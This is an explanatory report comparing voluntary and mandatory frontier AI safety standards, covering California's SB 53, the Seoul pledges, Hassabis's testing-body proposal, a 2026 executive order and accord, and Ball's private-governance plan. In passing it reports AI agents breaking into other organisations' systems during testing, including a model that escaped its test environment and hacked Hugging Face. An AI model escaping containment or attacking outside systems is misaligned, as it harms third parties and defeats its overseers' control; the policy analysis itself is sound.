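# Voluntary and mandatory safety standards for frontier AI, and how to move from one to the other

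## What makes an AI safety standard voluntary or mandatory?

A safety standard for frontier AI is a stated requirement for how a company tests, secures and releases its most capable AI models, specific enough that someone can check whether the company meets it. Developers began publishing such requirements for themselves in 2023. Governments collected joint pledges from them in 2023 and 2024, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of those promises into law. Developers still handle severe risks mostly under standards that they chose or wrote. Several proposals would keep standards voluntary for a trial period and make them binding once they have been shown to work. Critics doubt that the standards would become binding, or that they would do so in time.

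### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. To decide which developers a law covers, lawmakers need a threshold they can measure. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual gross revenue above $500 million. New York's legislators adopted the same revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Computing power and revenue are only indirect measures of danger, but a company can know both before testing what its model can do.

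A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it does when they are reached. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. All twelve documents describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

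The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR excerpted contains a typical commitment not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model reaches this threshold if it can give people with only a basic technical background real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI released a model that it had rated High, but the framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

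Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. For example, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks. An independent audit covers much more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor may do a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer does what its framework says, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. An auditor may also do an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough.

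### Who writes the standard, and what follows a breach

Trade lawyers use the word "standard" only for voluntary measures. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a measure that a government makes compulsory is a "technical regulation", according to the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. People who work on AI policy use "standard" for both, so the word "voluntary" or "mandatory" is needed to distinguish them.

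The clearest test of whether a safety standard is mandatory is whether a law requires the developer to meet it, with a penalty or a bar on release if it fails. Who wrote the standard is a separate question, although the word "voluntary" tends to suggest that the company did. Under SB 53, a large developer in California writes its own framework and picks its own thresholds, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply with them. Having a framework and following it is therefore mandatory, but the developer still chooses the level of safety in it. Committees outside the company write the international risk-management standards, yet a developer that adopts one and later drops it breaks no law.

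Several arrangements fall between a company's private policy and a licence to release a model. The table lists them in order of increasing obligation.

| Arrangement | Who decides the content | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own framework | The company | Criticism | The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 |
| A joint public pledge | Companies and governments together | Criticism, and loss of government goodwill | White House 2023, Seoul 2024 |
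| An outside standard, adopted by choice | A standards body | Loss of a certificate, if there is one | ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management |
| A law that makes companies publish and follow their own framework | The company, under headings that the law lists | A civil penalty | California's SB 53 |
| A law that sets the framework's minimum content | The legislature or a regulator | A penalty, even if the company kept to its own text | The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice come nearest |
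| Approval before release | A regulator | The company may not release the product | Licensing of new medicines |

A company that has only published its own framework can also rewrite it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, credits frontier labs with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required. But it rates their commitments as failing on accountability, because the labs revise them unilaterally and do not have to justify safety decisions to any outside forum.

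### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

A joint pledge gives several companies a common text and a government as witness. On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would:

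- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts
- share information on managing risks with one another, governments, civil society and academia
- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that a thief would need in order to run the model
- help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop watermarks or other means of telling users that content is AI-generated
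- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and where their use is appropriate
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The fact sheet does not specify a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back, or a penalty for breaking a commitment. The administration treated the commitments as a first step, and announced in the same document that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. By the end of 2023, fifteen companies had made the commitments.

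At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained more demanding commitments from sixteen companies: the original seven, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk under the threshold. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

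The Seoul text let companies define their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and change their approach if they publicly explained why. They promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part in judging the risks and the framework. A company could therefore keep its word with a lenient framework. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'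 AI development*.

### From outside standards to prior approval

Outside standards are written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rather than by the company itself. These bodies work by consensus and review their standards about every five years. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares ISO's risk-management documents with the frameworks of five large developers and finds weaknesses in both. The frameworks address specific frontier dangers and state what should trigger an evaluation, but they often don't explain how the company defines risk or why it chose a particular threshold. The ISO documents are strict about such reasoning, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. An international standard can later become the basis of law, since WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant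 international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

SB 53 imposes binding requirements on large developers but leaves them to write the safety rules themselves. It lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of third-party assessors and the security of model weights, but it doesn't say what level is good enough for any of them. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could raise a threshold it found inconvenient and still comply.

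A law on minimum content would close that gap. The EU's Code of Practice, excerpted in METR's survey, has an example of such content. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Developers sign the Code by choice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, so it combines an outside standard with a legal duty.

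Prior approval is the only arrangement in the table that requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. Under the others, the company decides for itself, and the authorities have to find any fault afterwards. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model, but nobody has to approve the summary.

### How a promise can gain legal force without a new law

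A voluntary promise is not always free of legal consequence, because older and more general laws may attach to it.

**Deception law** is the law that most obviously applies to a public pledge. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business conduct in the United States, which includes any material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026). The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the White House pledges on this ground, and that the states have almost identical powers. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two voluntary programmes for transferring personal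 data from Europe. It judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves, so careful drafting does not always protect a company.

Deception law is a limited way to enforce voluntary commitments. Kelley Drye conceded that much of the 2023 text was vague or concerned future action, and thought promises to test systems and report their limitations would be the easiest to enforce. Companies can limit their liability by promising little, and may avoid deceiving anyone if they openly withdraw a promise before departing from it. Recent federal cases have concerned marketing rather than safety commitments. DLA Piper (2026) counted three that the FTC had filed since April 2025 over deceptive AI-related marketing, including one alleging that Growth Cave had misrepresented its "AI software" to customers. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case that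 does involve safety claims. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the complaint opens with a company post about ChatGPT's safety and alleges that it was untrue. But the dispute concerns harm to users of a consumer product, not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address.

**Purchasing terms** let a government require safety standards of its suppliers that it has not required by law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write frontier AI audits into their procurement rules, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defence. These rules would bind only developers that choose to sell to the government. Government contracts can also override mandatory standards. SB 53, for example, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal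 body.

**Private contracts** can make a safety standard binding on a smaller scale. A bank that buys access to a model could write the developer's safety framework into the agreement and would then have a claim if the developer departed from it, though people outside the agreement usually would not. A summit pledge is seldom a contract by itself, because nobody gives the company anything in return. The developer often has more say over a contract's terms. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually admit outside assessors under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

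**Insurance** could give a developer a financial reason to keep its promises, if insurers made cover conditional on an audit or on particular safety practices. This depends on insurers being willing to carry the risk, because an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect how a developer manages it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

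**Negligence** is potentially the broadest of these routes, because the injured person need not have bought anything or read any pledge. A court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that a practice can begin as a voluntary commitment, become common in the industry, and eventually become the standard a court uses to judge whether a developer was careless. A claimant in California could cite SB 53, in which the legislature found that publishing and using a framework was already "an industry best practice". SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies intact.

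Industry custom can also help a defendant. If most developers do little testing, a company that does the same can argue that it behaved reasonably, although a court may still find the whole industry's practice too lax. A claimant also has to wait until harm occurs, then trace it to the developer's lapse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer might be unable to pay damages for the largest of these harms, so the prospect of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the harm warrants.

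## What voluntary-first path is being tried in the United States?

A voluntary-first path starts with a voluntary trial and then moves to a binding rule. By early December 2026, the United States had two schemes that could serve as the first step. In June, President Trump ordered a system for showing advanced models to the federal government before release. In September, six companies signed an accord with him on internal controls and audits. Neither scheme has a trigger, meaning a date, event or test result that would make the voluntary standard binding. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan in July that includes the second step but leaves its timing open.

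### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States create a standards body to test the most capable models. He took as his pattern the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan would work as follows:

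1. The United States sets up the body under federal oversight. Most of the money comes from the industry, because the body would have to pay for first-rate technical staff and for enough computing power to run large tests.
2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and sets thresholds on them. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and the organisation that built it becomes a "Frontier Lab".
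3. Frontier Labs voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the testing protocol has proved "effective and robust", a Frontier-class model has to pass it before anyone may deploy it in the US market.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Testers could also look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter at first, and dropping those that had become too easy. The body would consult the labs on the early tests, but would eventually write its own and withhold them from the labs so that nobody could tune a model to do well on them.

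The rules would apply to Frontier-class models from any country, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The switch from the third step to the fourth is the least developed part of the plan. Hassabis wrote that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the protocol had proved effective. He did not say whether the body's own board, a federal agency or Congress would judge that, what evidence they would need, or by when they would have to decide. He also did not specify what result would fail a model, or what legal power would keep a failed model off the market. Until the switch, nothing in the plan would stop a lab from releasing a model that had tested badly. Because "up to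 30 days" sets a maximum, a lab could hand over its model two days before release and still comply.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he hoped to have the body running "before year-end", with independent members holding a majority on its board. He called recent events "a bit of a wake-up call". In June the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. After that, a lab may well prefer a compulsory test with known rules to an improvised order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for binding regulation through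 an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The government's own scheme is narrower. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its full text. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a review of advanced models, in consultation with other offices. They had to build a classified process for measuring how capable a model is in cybersecurity, and decide at what level it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer could:

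- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government to choose those trusted partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even if the reviews worked well, the officials who run them could not use the order to make review a condition of release. Hassabis's fourth step would therefore need another legal basis, such as a law passed by Congress.

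Section 5 of the order preserves any authority that the law already grants agencies, which presumably includes the export controls that froze Anthropic's models. A developer can therefore decline the voluntary review without breaking the order, but the government might still use its other powers to restrict the developer's model.

Google and Microsoft had agreed in May, before Trump signed the order, to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. An earlier draft of the order would have gone further, with a much longer review window, as Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), and the final version took months of infighting to settle.

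The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August the White House presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold for covered models is also secret. However, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order does not classify the framework itself.

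Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that the briefing did not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review them. The reviewers will keep each model in a high-security environment and log access to it. The developer's employees may also have limited access during the review. That would touch on the risk from a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which earlier governance proposals often missed.

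Accounts differ on the review period. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described access "at least 30 days" before public release, whereas Nolan's account and the June order both give it as "up to" 30 days. Only the "at least" wording guarantees reviewers any time. Outsiders cannot tell which is correct without the published text.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, although Hassabis would have included them. Nolan noted that this exempts the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The exemption may not help open-weight developers commercially if customers come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

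Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook fails if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a frontier AI bill, wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

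Secrecy also makes the framework less useful as a trial of a future binding standard. If Congress asked in a year whether the reviews had been effective and robust, the officials who ran them and the companies that took part would hold nearly all the evidence.

### The labs' plan for their own body

Hassabis had wanted federal oversight for his standards body, and the labs' first plan included it. The White House drafted an executive order to establish that oversight, but too few administration officials backed the order, and the plan stalled. The Information reported on 24 September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began to plan a body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (relayed by Stan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

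The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports did not describe any enforcement powers. As of late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and a working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

The companies again based their plan on FINRA, but the plan no longer includes federal oversight, which is an important part of FINRA's structure. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. The Standards Authority could expel a member or refuse to certify an auditor, if its founders gave it those powers, but it could not keep a model off the US market. At most, it could supply the tested protocol that Hassabis described, and someone else would have to make passing it mandatory.

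### The September accord

The White House announced its accord with the companies on 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. One of OpenAI's models had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and local opposition to data centres was growing.

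The one-page accord is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* went through its four commitments. Each company would:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
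- have an internal team make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended
- hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess independently whether the control and monitoring systems work as intended
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive reports from the auditors and the teams running the controls.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which made the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. All six signatories had already joined the Seoul commitments, SpaceX through xAI.

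The accord's signatories promise to hire an outside auditor, which the Seoul companies did not. But the accord is weaker than the Seoul text in that none of its four commitments sets a threshold for intolerable risk or requires a company to hold back a model that exceeds one. Three of the commitments concern checking and overseeing the controls, and each company decides what those controls are. An auditor who checks only whether they work "as intended" is doing a compliance audit, which doesn't assess whether the controls are adequate.

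Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution because "the biggest people in the world" had signed it. "Morally binding" suggests that the signatories' public word, given alongside the president's, holds them to the accord. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. When asked about misuse of the technology, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as deception.

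The text does mention a second step, acknowledging that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start". But this wording does not commit anyone to codification, and the text does not name a condition that would lead to it. The two parties to the accord therefore left the second step to Congress, which was at an impasse by Duball's account. Trump promised on the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, and Duball reported that he still opposed federal legislation.

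### The task force and the December deadlines

At the signing Trump suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its vice chairs. Ferguson therefore helps oversee the accord, although Trump did not mention the commission at the signing.

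The task force has to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counted the 120 days from then, which would make the report due by 12 February 2027. The report is the closest thing to a decision point on the American path, because the task force could use it to recommend that parts of the accord become law. The task force doesn't have to do so, and its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

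Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for labs to alert the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning carried no legal penalty, but a company might still take it seriously because the government had already frozen one developer's models that summer.

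The accord had no dates, but the White House published a set of deadlines after task force officials met the six companies on 3 December. The table combines the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, with the wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | How firm the undertaking is |
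|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim to" |

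These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company whom it has hired and where its roadmap is, which was impossible with the September text. But the deadlines mostly cover setup, so a company could meet them all before an auditor had examined any models.

The order of these steps is also awkward. Companies may hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check against, and board committees may meet on the day those standards are due. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month to produce anything for the committee, so the first compliance reviews will probably rely largely on what management reports.

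Several parts of the process have no deadline. Stan noted that the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. The companies have no date for completing the controls on their roadmaps, apart from the minimum standards due in January, and neither they nor the government has set a date for deciding whether to codify the accord. The five deadlines that do exist carry no penalty. A company that missed them all would face criticism and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but it would not have broken any law.

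### Reactions to the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new regulation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) said the accord charts a path towards self-regulation and is "in many ways a positive step", but leaves other questions in frontier AI governance unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that safety research needs that freedom too.

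The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. A professional auditor made a narrower case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asking for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach more fundamentally. He told reporters that only "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers would reduce the harms. He argues that the race pushes companies into unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. If so, an accord that leaves those consequences with the public gives a company little reason to slow down when its controls become expensive. Liability would make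 the company pay for the harm it caused, whether or not it had kept its promises.

Courts may begin to settle some of this before the task force reports or Congress acts. Duball observed that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. The claim relies on a California law against unauthorised access to computers, so it does not depend on anything OpenAI promised at the White House.

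## What are the arguments for voluntary standards first, and for binding rules now?

Supporters of a voluntary phase mostly argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good law for frontier AI. Supporters of binding rules argue that companies in a race will neglect public safety until the law stops them. The two arguments are compatible. Even the companies that made the first pledges treated them as temporary. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep their pledges until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

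### The case for a voluntary phase

A law that requires a safety test has to describe the test precisely enough for a court to tell whether a developer passed it, but researchers are not sure which tests are right. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that companies' safety policies rely heavily on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, although nobody had established best practices for them. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) still found that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing systems. If legislators write the wrong test into law, developers will work to pass it and may neglect the dangers it misses.

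Lawmakers have already had this trouble with thresholds. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many thresholds date from before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. Those thresholds would have missed the new models, which were plainly at the frontier. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* also calls the computing-power thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order arbitrary.

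Uncertainty about tests is a good reason not to write any particular test into a statute, but a legislature could still require developers to keep risks acceptable and let a regulator judge the evidence. Weak tests are also a poor basis for trusting a developer's decision to release a model, because a test that often misses a danger cannot show that the danger is absent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

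Supporters of a voluntary phase also point out that the expertise is inside the companies. Schuett and colleagues observe that frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them far more than other institutions can, and give them unrestricted access to the models. Google has proposed bringing some of that expertise into oversight through a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, an industry-funded body that would operate under a federal agency's supervision and could pay competitive salaries. But Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that Google would then help define what counts as an AI problem, as well as recommend the rules.

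The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the labs advise on the rules but not decide them. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. A regulator may also need less expertise than a developer. Schuett and colleagues think that judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate is much easier than specifying them in advance.

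Speed is another argument for starting with voluntary standards. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), new capabilities emerge faster than agencies can make rules. A company can change its own framework within days, but laws are harder to correct, even when they defeat their own purpose. Wildeford's example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which a full review can take more than four or five years. These reviews have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

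However, a company that can tighten its framework within days can also loosen it that quickly. Legislators can let an agency update technical details without passing a new law each time, although the agency would still have to keep up with the technology. The pace of AI can also be a reason to introduce binding rules sooner. Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into regulation, and fears that AI developers may build dangerous systems before a voluntary phase ends.

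Wildeford's main argument for voluntary commitments is that they lay the groundwork for legislation. Individual companies first set their own policies, as Anthropic did. Governments then gather companies around shared goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul, and the companies work out how to meet them. What works becomes industry best practice. If too few companies follow these practices, or if the practices prove insufficient, legislators can make them compulsory and add requirements that the companies never volunteered. By then legislators have some evidence that the rule is workable and won't backfire.

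A trial of this kind can show that a safety practice is feasible and what it costs. It shows much less about companies that would rather not take part, because participants volunteer and usually choose the conditions. Wildeford also doubts that AI developers can learn from disasters as other industries have. The Austin Dam's collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led Pennsylvania to pass its first dam safety law. A global catastrophe caused by an AI system might leave nobody alive to pass a law in response. The lessons of a voluntary phase would therefore have to come from tests and near misses, which developers would have to share with people outside the company.

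One argument against mandates is that they overburden small firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $5 million audit is 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but half of revenue for one that brings in $10 million. Another argument is that mandates protect large firms from competition. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes how this happened with radio spectrum. Broadcast licences were meant to prevent interference and to promote diversity, competition and fairness, but industry pressure turned them into a way to protect licence holders' business interests.

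A revenue threshold like California's deals with the first problem, at least until smaller companies grow past it. Large companies can still shape the rules, but they can shape voluntary standards too, and with less resistance. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their planned Standards Authority, they will write the first version of its rules before any smaller competitor joins.

Finally, a country that regulates alone may not reach the main frontier developers. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, used this argument on 6 December 2026 to reject a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. As Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported, he pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and warned that unilateral British rules could restrict access to overseas technology.

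This argument is stronger in Britain than in the United States. A country can apply its rules to every company that sells there, but a developer could give up British customers more easily than American ones. American law also reaches most of the leading developers directly. It would have little effect on Chinese models that are used in China or that anyone can download, but a voluntary American standard would have no more effect on them.

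### Ball's proposal for private governance

Dean Ball worked at several policy organisations when he wrote the 2025 proposal, and has since joined OpenAI. It would leave developers free to stay out, but would use the law to reward those that join. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. Applicants have to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
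2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and apply for certification. The body audits the developer every year against its published standards.
3. A certified developer gains a "safe harbour", meaning protection from certain lawsuits. People harmed by someone else's misuse of its model can't sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongful injury to other people and their property.
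4. The developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

The safe harbour covers only misuse by others. If a company's own model escaped from a test environment and defrauded people, victims could still sue. Ball also suggests a weaker version that would give full protection only for harms below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. For harms above that limit, courts might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could try to prove otherwise.

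Ball's plan relies on competition between the private bodies. Ball hopes that they will try different methods, including AI systems that write tests and monitor compliance, and that competition will keep their costs down. But developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a body's licence is revoked, every developer it certified should lose the safe harbour. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since it could lose its own protection because of another client's failure.

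Ball prefers this to a single government regulator partly because interest groups could influence one. Regulated companies often shape their own regulation, but lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose income AI threatens, could also press a central regulator to make AI less useful, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review its output. Government agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them properly. Ball cites the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has been short of money despite bipartisan support for the controls.

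Ball also thinks courts are poorly suited to setting standards for AI development. Juries with no special knowledge would set the first rules, in whatever order accidents brought them cases. Only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Ball also compares AI to the telephone network, where a fraud victim cannot sue the phone company.

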